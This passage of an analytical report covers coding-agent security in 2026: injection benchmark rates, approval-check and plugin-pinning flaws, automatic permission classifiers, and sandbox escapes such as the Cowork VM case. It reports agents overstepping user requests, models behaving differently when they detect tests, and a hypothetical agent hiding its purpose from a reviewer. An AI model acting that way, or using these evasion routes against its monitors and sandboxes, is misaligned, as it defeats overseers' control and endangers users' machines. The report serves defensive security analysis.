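| Model | One attempt, reported | 15 attempts, by the formula | Range from rounding | 15 attempts, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% to 3.7% | 2.0% |
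| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 6.5% to 7.9% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 37.2% to 38.1% | 20.0% |

The rest comes from dependence between attempts. Scenarios differ in difficulty, so an attacker who has failed 14 times is probably facing a hard one and is likely to fail again. Suppose attacks on Opus 5 never succeeded in 27 of the 28 scenarios and succeeded 5.6% of the time in the other. The average success rate for one attempt would be 0.2%. With 15 attempts, an attacker would succeed 58% of the time in the weak scenario and never in the others, for an average of 2.1%, close to the reported figure. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic does not publish the results by scenario.

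The same thing happens whenever scenarios differ. If scenario i has its own rate pᵢ, the m scenarios have an average rate p̄, and attempts within a scenario are independent, then

(1/m) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)ⁿ

The two sides are equal only if n = 1 or every scenario is equally hard. Otherwise many of the extra attempts go to scenarios that the attacker has already broken or will hardly ever break.

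In Anthropic's computer-use test, the attacker succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times. All of these successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where 7.5% of the 200 attempts worked. If all the scenarios had been equally hard, 200 attempts at each would be expected to break about nine of them. In the coding test, the same calculation predicts 27 broken scenarios for Opus 5 with thinking, but the attacker broke 13.

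Most jobs may carry less risk than the average rate, but jobs that resemble the weak scenario carry much more. Developers can't tell from the published figures which jobs those are.

### Many agents reading at once

The benchmark's 2.0% figure measures how often one attacker succeeds against a scenario in 15 attempts. A developer who starts 15 sub-agents cannot treat it as the chance that an attacker will take control of one of them, because the sub-agents might all read the same hostile page, 15 pages from different sources, or no hostile page at all.

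Some limits do hold however the agents' failures are related. If each of n agents meets an attack that has probability p of capturing it, then

p ≤ P(at least one captured) ≤ np

If each of 15 agents has a 0.2% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised lies between 0.2% and 3.0%. It is probably nearer the bottom of that range when every agent runs the same model and reads the same page, because malicious text that fails on one copy will usually fail on another. It is nearer the top when the agents read unrelated attacks.

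The expected number of captured agents is np whether or not their failures are independent. If 10,000 agents each meet one such attack, the expected number of successes is 20. With independent failures, the actual number would usually be close to 20. With strong dependence, most attacks would capture no agents, but an occasional one would capture a large share of the agents that read it. The average is the same for both patterns, but the second is more worrying for a company whose agents all run the same model.

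These calculations are only as accurate as the estimate of p. The benchmark's 0.2% applies once an agent has encountered one of the selected attacks. Most pages contain no attack, so the chance per page read is far lower. A new attack written for the current model may succeed much more often. The tests by He and colleagues suggest that a harness can also raise p by mislabelling the text.

### Zero successes and 80%

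Anthropic's best result comes from its browser test, which makes ten attack attempts in each of 129 environments. The agent ran in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts on Opus 5 with thinking succeeded, across 11 environments, and none succeeded with auto mode on. For Opus 4.8, auto mode cut the success rate from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. The safeguards therefore reduced successful attacks more than the newer model did.

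The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on the result of zero broken environments out of 129. The article also reports that OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Both statements can be true, because the test covered only certain attacks. Even for attacks of the kind tested, the true rate of broken environments could be up to 2.9%, by the formula used earlier for the Nanjing baseline.

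Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that, a month after the card appeared, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to execute harmful code from material it had downloaded, with a success rate he put at 80%.

Both results can be right because they measure different things. Anthropic's zero is the success rate across a collection of attacks it had assembled for the browser, so it doesn't measure how hard it is for a skilled person to find an attack that works. Rehberger's 80% is the rate for one attack on a different product, auto mode. He published that attack because it worked, so its success rate isn't an estimate for typical attacks on auto mode. Willison does not say how many runs the 80% is based on, but an attack that works even half the time would be serious.

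The attack was also of a kind that Anthropic's injection tests would not necessarily include. Willison first presented it as a prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction that Claude never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Claude ran what looked like ordinary code, and the danger was in the files around that code. Willison calls this a "confused environment attack", although the difference hardly matters to a developer whose machine is compromised.

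This weakens one of Anthropic's arguments for auto mode. The company reasons that the probes examine incoming text and the classifier examines outgoing actions, so an attack has to defeat each of them independently. If each missed one attack in ten and their failures were independent, both would miss only one in a hundred. But an attack with no visible instruction and no visibly dangerous command can pass both for much the same reason, so multiplying the two miss rates understates the chance that both miss. The formula for repeated attempts also assumes independence, and it fails when attempts share a difficulty.

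In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected the compromise and tried to stop the harmful process, but auto mode's classifier, which had let the process start, blocked the command. An attack success rate does not capture this kind of error, because the error occurs after the attack has succeeded.

A vendor can get closer to Rehberger's method by paying outsiders to attack its newest model. Anthropic's earlier system cards included results from a live bug bounty of this kind. Anthropic was still preparing the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the July card, so the card's adaptive coding results come from tests with an attacker trained on older models.

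### Delegation and awareness of being tested

The July card describes no prompt injection test in which a main agent delegates work to sub-agents. At Anthropic's request, Claude Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of the card's alignment chapter and noted a related gap. Internal reports and early measurements suggested that Opus 5 can pass sub-agents' claims on to users without verifying them. Wang and Mannby observed the same weakness. Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable and plans to cover sub-agents in future assessments.

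In the same card, Anthropic also reports testing whether its models refuse harmful user requests in Claude Code. This test is more relevant to the relabelling attack of He and colleagues, which makes an outsider's request look like the user's. Anthropic ran 61 malicious prompts, such as requests to write malware, ten times each. Opus 5 refused 89.00% and Sonnet 5 refused 92.37%.

Opus 5 failed to refuse about one in nine openly malicious user requests, while fewer than one in 170 injection attempts in the coding test succeeded. The two tests used different requests, so the ratio doesn't measure the effect of relabelling injected text as a user request. But it is a reason to doubt that a very low injection rate carries over to a sub-agent whose harness has lost track of where the text came from.

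Newer models have not improved in every respect. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models in Anthropic's comparison, which excluded the extra safeguards in its products. Mythos 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, but Anthropic says it accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily. The forged approvals that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe would exploit that tendency.

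Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that in Anthropic's behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

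The audit covered alignment in general, not prompt injection, so the 43% cannot be used to correct an attack success rate. A model that follows planted instructions less often when it detects signs of a test would be easier to attack in real use than in the laboratory. Anthropic could check for this by running the same attacks in settings that differ only in how much they resemble a test.

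## Approval checks and the flaws reported in them

When a model follows a planted instruction or misjudges what its user wants, an approval check can still stop the resulting action before it runs. The check has to identify the action that will actually run, describe it accurately, and present it to a person or model able to judge it. In 2026, researchers found products that failed to meet each of these requirements.

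It can be hard to tell what even an ordinary command will run. If a developer approves `npm test` and chooses not to be asked again, the approval still applies after somebody changes the project's test script.

### Checks that did not cover what ran

Between 13 and 16 October 2026, five security advisories appeared for coding agents and a toolkit for building them. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Coding-Agenten*, the software in all five cases checks something other than what finally runs. Each flaw has a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

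| Product | Affected versions | CVE and severity | What escaped the check | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | Before 2.25.4 | CVE-2026-109429, high | Part of a shell command | 2.25.4 |
| Roo Code | All, up to 3.54.0 | CVE-2026-110202, high | A command the user had not allowed | None |
| JetBrains Junie CLI | Before 26.8.3 | CVE-2026-111091, high | Tool servers set up by the project | 26.8.3 |
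| Z.ai ZCode | 3.11.2.6792 | CVE-2026-88755, high | Tool servers set up by the project | Unclear |
| Claude Agent SDK for Python | Before 0.2.121 | CVE-2026-96620, critical | A session ID supplied by an outsider | 0.2.121 |

Mistral Vibe and Roo Code check shell commands against a list of allowed ones. This works only if the harness interprets each command exactly as the shell does. Both products interpreted some commands differently, so the shell ran something that the harness had not approved. In Roo Code, the flaw mattered only if the user had turned on automatic approval, but an attacker could then exploit it through text in a project file. Roo Code's developers archived the project in May, so the flaw will not be fixed, although the extension can still be installed and run.

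Junie CLI and ZCode fit the pattern less well because, as Cornelißen notes, they had no approval check to get around. As soon as a user opened a project, ZCode connected to every external tool server the project listed, running the project's own commands to start them. Claude Code asks the user first in interactive sessions. It can't ask in unattended runs, so it loads the project's servers without approval. The GitHub automation in the GitInject experiments runs unattended and routinely handles code from strangers.

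The flaw in the Claude Agent SDK has the highest severity rating but the narrowest precondition. It affected only applications that accepted a session ID from somebody else, for example in a web address. Severity ratings measure how much damage an attack could do and how easily, but not how many users are exposed.

Although the five advisories were published within four days, the flaws did not all appear that week. Mistral had released its fix on 12 September and Anthropic on 17 July, so users who updated promptly were protected from those flaws well before the advisories came out.

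### Plugins that did not match their reviewed version

A plugin adds tools or instructions to a coding agent and usually has the same access as the agent. To stop a plugin's owner from adding harmful code after a review, a marketplace can "pin" the plugin by recording the exact version that reviewers approved. The agent should then install only that version.

*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, describes how this failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make the agent install different code, and the agent would still report the approved version. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim only needs to have the plugin. Even a sound decision by the reviewers could give no protection, because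 it applied to code that the agent did not install.

Anthropic fixed the flaw with Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it with Codex 0.146.0. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that as of 21 September Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and that Google would not fix Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product. The fix is one line of code that compares the installed version with the pinned one and stops if they differ.

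Companies that rely on public notices could easily have missed the problem. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no CVE for it, and the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179, dated 16 June, do not mention the fix. GitHub's documentation for Copilot described pinned plugins as immune to this sort of change.

The attacker must control the plugin's repository, and could be a dishonest author, someone with a stolen account, or a new owner. AIR argues that this is realistic and reports that in earlier cases 925 add-ons already in use were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR sells protection for agent add-ons. Its phrase "millions of agents affected" refers to agents that had the flaw, not agents that were attacked.

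A substituted plugin may also be able to avoid later checks. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a plugin can now carry code that runs inside Claude Code itself. Approval checks apply to actions the model requests, but that code might not need to make a request.

### Prompts that named the wrong file

Even when the harness correctly stops to ask for approval, the prompt can misdescribe the action. *GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, describes this flaw in six coding assistants. A hostile project could disguise a change to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer as an edit to one of the project's own files. The files at risk included those that control remote logins, so a single edit could give an outsider lasting access to the machine.

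| Product | Version Wiz lists | What the user saw | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.42 | Prompt with the project file's name | Report rejected, newer versions warn |
| Cursor | Before 3.0 | Proposed edit with the project file's name | Fixed in 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Google Antigravity | 1.19.6 | Prompt with the project file's name | Fixed in May |
| Amazon Q Developer | Language server before 1.69.0 | Undo button after the change | Fixed in 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
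| Windsurf | 1.9566 | Accept and reject buttons after the change | No fix announced |
| Augment | 0.754.3 | Nothing | No fix announced |

In the Claude Code case, the model's reasoning included the fact that the file was really Claude's own settings file, but the prompt left this out and asked the user only whether to edit a project file. Reading the prompt carefully would not have helped a user who had not inspected the project beforehand.

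It is unclear which versions of Claude Code had this fault. Wiz lists 2.1.42 as affected and observed warnings about the real target in 2.1.173 and later. Anthropic told Wiz that it had added the warning in 2.1.32, before Wiz reported the problem. If both accounts are right, the early warning did not cover the case that Wiz tested.

Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf made the change first and offered to reverse it afterwards. That is reasonable for a source file, since the user can restore the old text. It is much less safe for a file that controls logins, because an attacker may already have used the new access by the time the user clicks "reject". Augment didn't ask. In another test, it read a file of credentials outside the project and displayed its contents in the chat.

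Wiz recommends that harnesses work out the real target before showing a prompt, warn clearly when it lies outside the project, and write nothing until the user agrees.

Google owns Wiz, as SecurityWeek notes, and makes one of the six products, but the report still rates the flaw in Google's product as critical. Finding the same kind of mistake in six products is better evidence of a common design problem than finding it in one, although Wiz chose which products to test.

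These vulnerability reports show that the flaws existed in the versions tested, under the conditions described, but not how often they caused harm. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* says there is no evidence that anyone has exploited GhostApproval outside the laboratory. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there were none, because an edit that the user approved would look like ordinary work in most records.

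### People as reviewers

An approval check must also confirm that the answer comes from the user. Amazon's Kiro CLI did not do this before version 1.28.0. According to GCVE's *GHSA-cv6r-hx5v-c4m6* (2026), an attacker who could supply input to the program on the user's machine could make it run shell commands without the user's consent.

More often, the right person answers a prompt without reading it, which is likely when there are so many prompts. Anthropic says that developers using manual approval face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of Codex use at OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox, and each of these would have interrupted somebody under manual approval.

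The approval rate for Claude Code rose from 93%, in figures Anthropic published in March 2026, to the 97% mentioned earlier. Anthropic does not say whether it measured both in the same way, so the rise may not reflect a change in behaviour. Harmless requests may explain much of the high approval rate. The automatic reviewer in OpenAI's snapshot also approved 99% of requests (713 of 720).

Researchers can measure attention directly only by showing people something they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to do coding work in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

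Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, which blocked 937 (89%). It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

By these counts, the testers would have added little as a second check. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%. If both had reviewed every command, the share blocked would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

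The results support the idea that approval becomes habitual, but habit explains only part of the failure. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. So they approved about five out of six even before much fatigue could set in. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who had clicked through 50 prompts before seeing it may have been hasty from the beginning.

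The study probably exaggerates how careless developers are with their own machines, because the testers had nothing to lose. A professional who has spent months on a project has more reason to read a command that could delete it. Anthropic also ran the study to support a product decision. Even so, a real user would have to be several times more attentive than these testers to match auto mode on such commands.

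Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that they review more carefully when a question is infrequent and concerns the whole job. The difference may also arise because plans are wrong more often, or because users reject them over matters of taste.

### What an automatic reviewer sees

Automatic permission review uses a model to check commands instead of relying on the user, whose attention declines over time. In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked the same share of dangerous commands regardless of session length. Its weaknesses come from the limited information it receives and from mistakes in interpreting what the user wants.

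Anthropic withholds tool output from Claude Code's classifier. It also withholds the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. In Anthropic's tests, a classifier that received both was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

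Because of this restriction, when Claude cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked the number up or guessed it. The classifier also judges a description of the action, so it has the same problem that GhostApproval exposed in approval prompts for people. Rehberger's attack on auto mode got past the classifier with commands that looked ordinary.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff. The first stage flagged 8.5% of them (about 850), and after the second, 0.4% (about 40) were still blocked. The second stage also cleared some actions that it should have blocked. On 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, the share missed rose from 6.6%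 after the first stage to 17% after both.

When Codex requests permission to leave the sandbox, Auto-review evaluates the request based on the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this check should block actions such as sending secrets to untrusted places, searching for login credentials, weakening security in a broad or lasting way, and causing serious damage that the user can't undo. The user still has to approve access to an application before Codex can operate it through the screen.

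### How often automatic review is wrong

Both vendors publish error rates, most of them from their own tests. The rest come from a two-week trial in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
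| Claude Code, August 2026 | 1,053 commands from the study of testers | 11% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Apollo's synthetic attacks | 12%, then 7% after changes |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of overstepping | 9.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | MonitoringBench, hard version | 3.9% |

The rows can't be used to rank the two products, because each test used different cases. Even within OpenAI's test, the share of injections missed rises from 0.7% for those that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data to 9.8% when destructive deletions and tampering are included. OpenAI says the additional misses were mostly actions too minor to block, and that its researchers often agreed with the reviewer. The MonitoringBench test counted the reviewer as successful if it would have rejected at least one action in a session, which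 is easier than catching a particular action.

The 17% for Claude Code is the only figure in the table from real mistakes, but it is based on 52 cases, so the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier would treat that as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

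After Apollo shared some of its successful attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project, such as whether its repository is public. Apollo then tested the classifier on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is better evidence of a general improvement than retesting the shared attacks would have been.

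Wrong blocks are rarer for Claude Code, at 0.4% of ordinary actions. Codex's reviewer refused 0.9% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Codex sends only a small part of its actions to the reviewer. Across all Codex actions at OpenAI, including those inside the sandbox, the reviewer refused 0.07%.

Because dangerous actions are rare, most of the blocks that users see can be wrong even if a classifier rarely blocks harmless actions. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, Claude Code's classifier, at the March error rates, would block about 40 harmless actions in every 10,000 and catch the dangerous one 83% of the time. Only about one block in 50 would be justified. A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and tries another way, but a user who sees many wrong blocks may start to approve blocked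 actions out of habit.

This affects how to read one customer's experience. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier "is doing real work". But if each harmless action has an independent 0.4% chance of a wrong block, the chance of at least one in n actions is

1 − 0.996ⁿ

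which reaches 10% at about 26 actions. Wrong blocks alone could therefore account for the whole figure, even if no agent at Gusto had attempted anything dangerous.

### Tests of complete products

The reviewer's error rate does not measure how well the whole product resists an attack, because some harmful actions may never reach the reviewer. Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, tested complete products by running 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. With automatic review on, none of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in Claude Code 2.1.205. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex 0.144.5, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access.

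Judging by the difference, Codex's Auto-review mode prevented roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The reviewer caught 99.3% of synthetic injections in OpenAI's own test, but the two percentages measure different things. The later test also used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's browser extension. OpenAI had updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

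No attacks succeeded against Claude in auto mode, but this is weak evidence of how well auto mode works. Only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Claude models with no approval checks, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. The attacks were developed against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, so none of the tested models had been attacked with them before.

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, not to Claude Code use in general.

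### Why vendors prefer automatic review

Vendors' main argument is that constant prompts lead users to give up protection altogether. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its Codex users had allowed every command beginning with "python". According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had turned off approval checks at some point or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. The share with a standing rule for such commands was growing by about one percentage point a week. A reviewer that misses 17% of dangerous actions is a large improvement for these users, because their settings would let nearly everything through.

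Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every approval prompt, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. Whether the new default makes users safer overall depends on how many review prompts carefully, and the study of testers suggests that few do.

Vendors also have a commercial reason to have agents stop less often, because agents that seldom stop can work for hours and people use them more. Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although teams that adopt it may already have been more active.

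OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security. OpenAI's testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. An agent that deliberately hid its purpose could also submit a request that looked harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions. When routine work triggers too many reviews, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox's limits first, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more.

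## Sandboxes and the flaws reported in them

A sandbox limits the damage when an attacker has misled the model and the approval check has let a harmful command through. Anthropic calls this approach containment and distinguishes it from supervising each action. The company says it has put the most engineering effort into containment and that many of its most surprising security failures happened there.

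A sandbox restricts only the programs that run inside it. In many of the flaws researchers reported in 2026, the agent stayed within the sandbox's limits and a program outside the sandbox caused the damage.

### The layers

A sandbox needs to limit both which files a command can read or change and which servers it can contact. Anthropic explains that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys, and that without file limits, it could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access.

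With process isolation, the operating system applies the same limits to every program that a command starts. The harness cannot do this reliably because, as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains, it can inspect a command before the command runs but cannot inspect the programs that the command then starts.

Sandboxes also differ in how much they share with the rest of the machine. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles programs' requests for files and network connections. A container gives programs their own view of the files and network but normally uses the machine's kernel, so an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw may gain control of the whole machine. A virtual machine runs its own kernel. gVisor, a middle option, puts a substitute kernel between the program and the machine's kernel.

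| Layer | Kernel | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system limits | Shared with the machine | Claude Code's shell sandbox |
| Container | Shared with the machine | Docker development containers |
| gVisor container | Substitute in front of the real one | Code that Claude runs for users of claude.ai |
| Virtual machine | Its own | Claude Cowork in local mode |

InfoQ (2026) reports that the claude.ai containers run on Anthropic's infrastructure, are temporary and cannot reach the user's files. Claude Code can't be isolated that fully because it has to work on the developer's files. Its sandbox uses the operating system's own tools, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.

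### What passes through Claude Code's sandbox

When a user turns the sandbox on, it constrains only the shell commands that Claude runs and any programs those commands start, according to Anthropic. *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox redirect* (rulestack, 2026) notes that Claude's file-editing tools run outside the sandbox.

| Action | In the sandbox? |
|---|---|
| Claude runs `npm test` | Yes |
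| The test script starts another program | Yes |
| Claude edits a source file with its own tool | No |
| Claude fetches a web page with its own tool | No |
| The harness starts a local tool server or a hook | No |
| The user types a command at Claude Code's "!" prompt | Usually not |
| Claude retries a failed command outside the sandbox | No |

The harness's permission rules still apply to Claude's own tools, but they are weaker than operating-system limits. In an October 2026 test by rulestack, a rule that forbade Claude Code to read a file did not block four of 11 ways of getting its contents. An operating-system limit on reading would apply to any program in the sandbox, however it opened the file.

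Anthropic therefore says the shell sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended runs. A developer can run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, which also confines the file tools, and keep the shell sandbox on inside it.

### Whether sub-agents share a sandbox

Codex sub-agents inherit the session's sandbox limits, and Claude Code's probably do too. Adversa AI's *Claude Code Agent Security Risks* describes one program that runs with the user's rights, operates the tools and can manage parallel sub-agents. Because the sandbox applies to shell commands and not to agents, a sub-agent's commands should face the same restrictions as any other command in the session.

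Shared sandbox limits do not protect one sub-agent from another. If one sub-agent runs a compromised command, the command can change any project file, and another sub-agent may then read or run that file. The designs by Eisenach and colleagues, in which one agent reads private code and another searches the web, need a separate sandbox for each agent. Developers can get this separation today by running each agent in its own container or virtual machine.

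### What one compromised command could reach

Suppose an outsider has added hostile code to a project's test script, and the agent runs `npm test`. The developer's home folder contains private documents and the SSH keys that give access to other computers. A token for the company's cloud account is in an environment variable, a setting that programs inherit when they start.

In this example, the file limits let the command read and change the project and read the system files it needs, but nothing else. The network limits block every outside server. "No stored credentials" means the developer has also removed the token and any passwords from the project.

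| What the command could do | No sandbox | File limits only | File and network limits, no stored credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read private documents and SSH keys | Yes | No | No |
| Install something that runs at the next login | Yes | No | No |
| Use the cloud token | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send the source code to a stranger | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read the source code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change or delete project files | Yes | Yes | Yes |

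File limits don't protect the cloud token because the command inherits it without opening a file. NVIDIA warns that sandboxed programs often receive secrets this way, even when the job doesn't need them. Removing the token matters even with network limits, because those limits can fail or the job may need access to the service that the token opens.

Claude Code's sandbox does not match the table exactly. It limits writing by default but limits reading only if the user configures it to, according to an August 2026 guide by the programming blog Arrange Act Assert. If reading is unrestricted, the command could open the SSH keys, and only the network limits would stop it from sending them out.

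Even in the last column, the command can leave behind a file that some other program will run.

### Programs outside that trust the agent's files

Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI agents, studied this possibility and published seven findings about four products in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026). In almost every case, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran the file or acted on it, so the agent did not need to break its sandbox.

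| Product | What happened outside the sandbox | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | A privileged background service did work for the agent | Fixed |
| Cursor | An editor extension ran a program from the project | Fixed |
| Cursor | The editor's version-control feature ran code from the project | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The editor ran hooks that the project defined | Fixed in 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
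| Codex CLI | A command on the list of safe commands ran other code | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Google Antigravity | Operating-system features that the sandbox had left open ran code | Downgraded by Google |
| Google Antigravity | The editor ran a task that the agent had defined | Downgraded by Google |

The outside program in these cases is a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story. It has the developer's full rights and uses them on behalf of an agent that lacks them. Provenance is lost here too, because an editor that loads a project's settings has no record of whether the developer or the agent wrote them.

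Editors ran code from project settings long before agents existed, and developers rely on this feature to build and test their work. Cohen and colleagues argue that this was acceptable while people wrote and reviewed those settings. They advise vendors to require approval before an agent creates or changes anything that runs automatically, to apply the agent's limits to helper programs where possible, and to record who created each file. Pillar's own product keeps such records.

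The series overstates the problem when it concludes that an agent able to write other programs' future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place". The attacker must first mislead the agent, then find a program outside the sandbox that acts on a file the agent can write. Vendors had closed five of the seven routes by the time the series appeared. Google gave the two Antigravity findings a lower priority because it considered them hard to exploit. It noted that one of them depended on deceiving the user or on the user trusting a hostile repository.

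### Flaws in Claude Code's sandbox

CVE-2026-88968 affects Claude Code on macOS in versions below 2.1.251. According to rulestack, code running inside the shell sandbox could cause Claude's file tool to write an edit outside the project. An attacker therefore needed code in the sandbox already, but could use it to affect files that the code could not change directly.

Other records describe related faults in earlier versions:

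| Flaw | Affected versions | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25725 | Before 2.1.2 | Control of a settings file that Claude Code later trusted |
| CVE-2026-39861 | Before 2.1.64 | A change to a file outside the project |
| Network flaw with no CVE | October 2025 until 2.1.88 | A way past the network limits |
| CVE-2026-55607 | From 2.1.38 until 2.1.163 | Code running outside the sandbox |
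| CVE-2026-88968 | Below 2.1.251, on macOS | A change to a file outside the project |

OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) and *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) both rate their flaws 7.7 out of 10 for severity. NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes nearly the same outcome as CVE-2026-88968. In these last two cases, the sandbox confined the shell command but not the file tool. Anthropic can fix each flaw of this kind when somebody finds it, but new ones may keep appearing as long as a tool inside the sandbox and a tool outside it work on the same files.

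Users had little chance to learn about the network flaw, because Anthropic reportedly assigned it no CVE and left the fix out of the release notes. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* reports that the flaw had existed since the network sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025, and that Anthropic released the fix on 31 March 2026. Anthropic said it had found and fixed the problem before the researchers reported it.

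An earlier flaw did receive a number, CVE-2025-66479, but Anthropic assigned the number to a software library that Claude Code uses. The security researcher Guan told SecurityWeek that most Claude Code users do not know the library exists. A team with the vulnerable configuration could have worked from 20 October to 26 November 2025 without knowing that its sandbox was "effectively off".

### Claude Cowork and virtual machines

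On a Mac, Claude Cowork runs inside a Linux virtual machine and is meant to access only the folders that the user has chosen, according to 9to5Mac. In July 2026, Accomplish AI showed that an agent could bypass both protections. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that the agent could read files across the Mac, including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

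The attack used CVE-2026-46331, a Linux kernel flaw that gave the agent full control inside the virtual machine. TechRadar calls it a zero-day (a flaw with no available fix), but according to InternetUA's *Claude несподівано отримав повний доступ до Mac* (2026), Linux developers had fixed it in mid-June. Such a fix doesn't protect a virtual machine until someone updates its kernel.

The agent reached the Mac's files not only because of the kernel flaw but also because the virtual machine had access to the whole system. With the Mac's own files available to it, the virtual machine's separate kernel offered little protection. The researchers advised users to share only selected folders with the virtual machine, in read-only form. According to InternetUA, they believe that with this and some further restrictions, even an attacker with full control of the virtual machine could not harm the Mac.

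Anthropic issued no patch for local mode, but its next update made Cowork run tasks in the cloud by default. This removed the problem for most users, though not for those who chose to keep running Cowork locally. 9to5Mac reports that around half a million Mac users had exposed sessions. That figure includes everyone with the vulnerable setup, whether or not anyone took their files.

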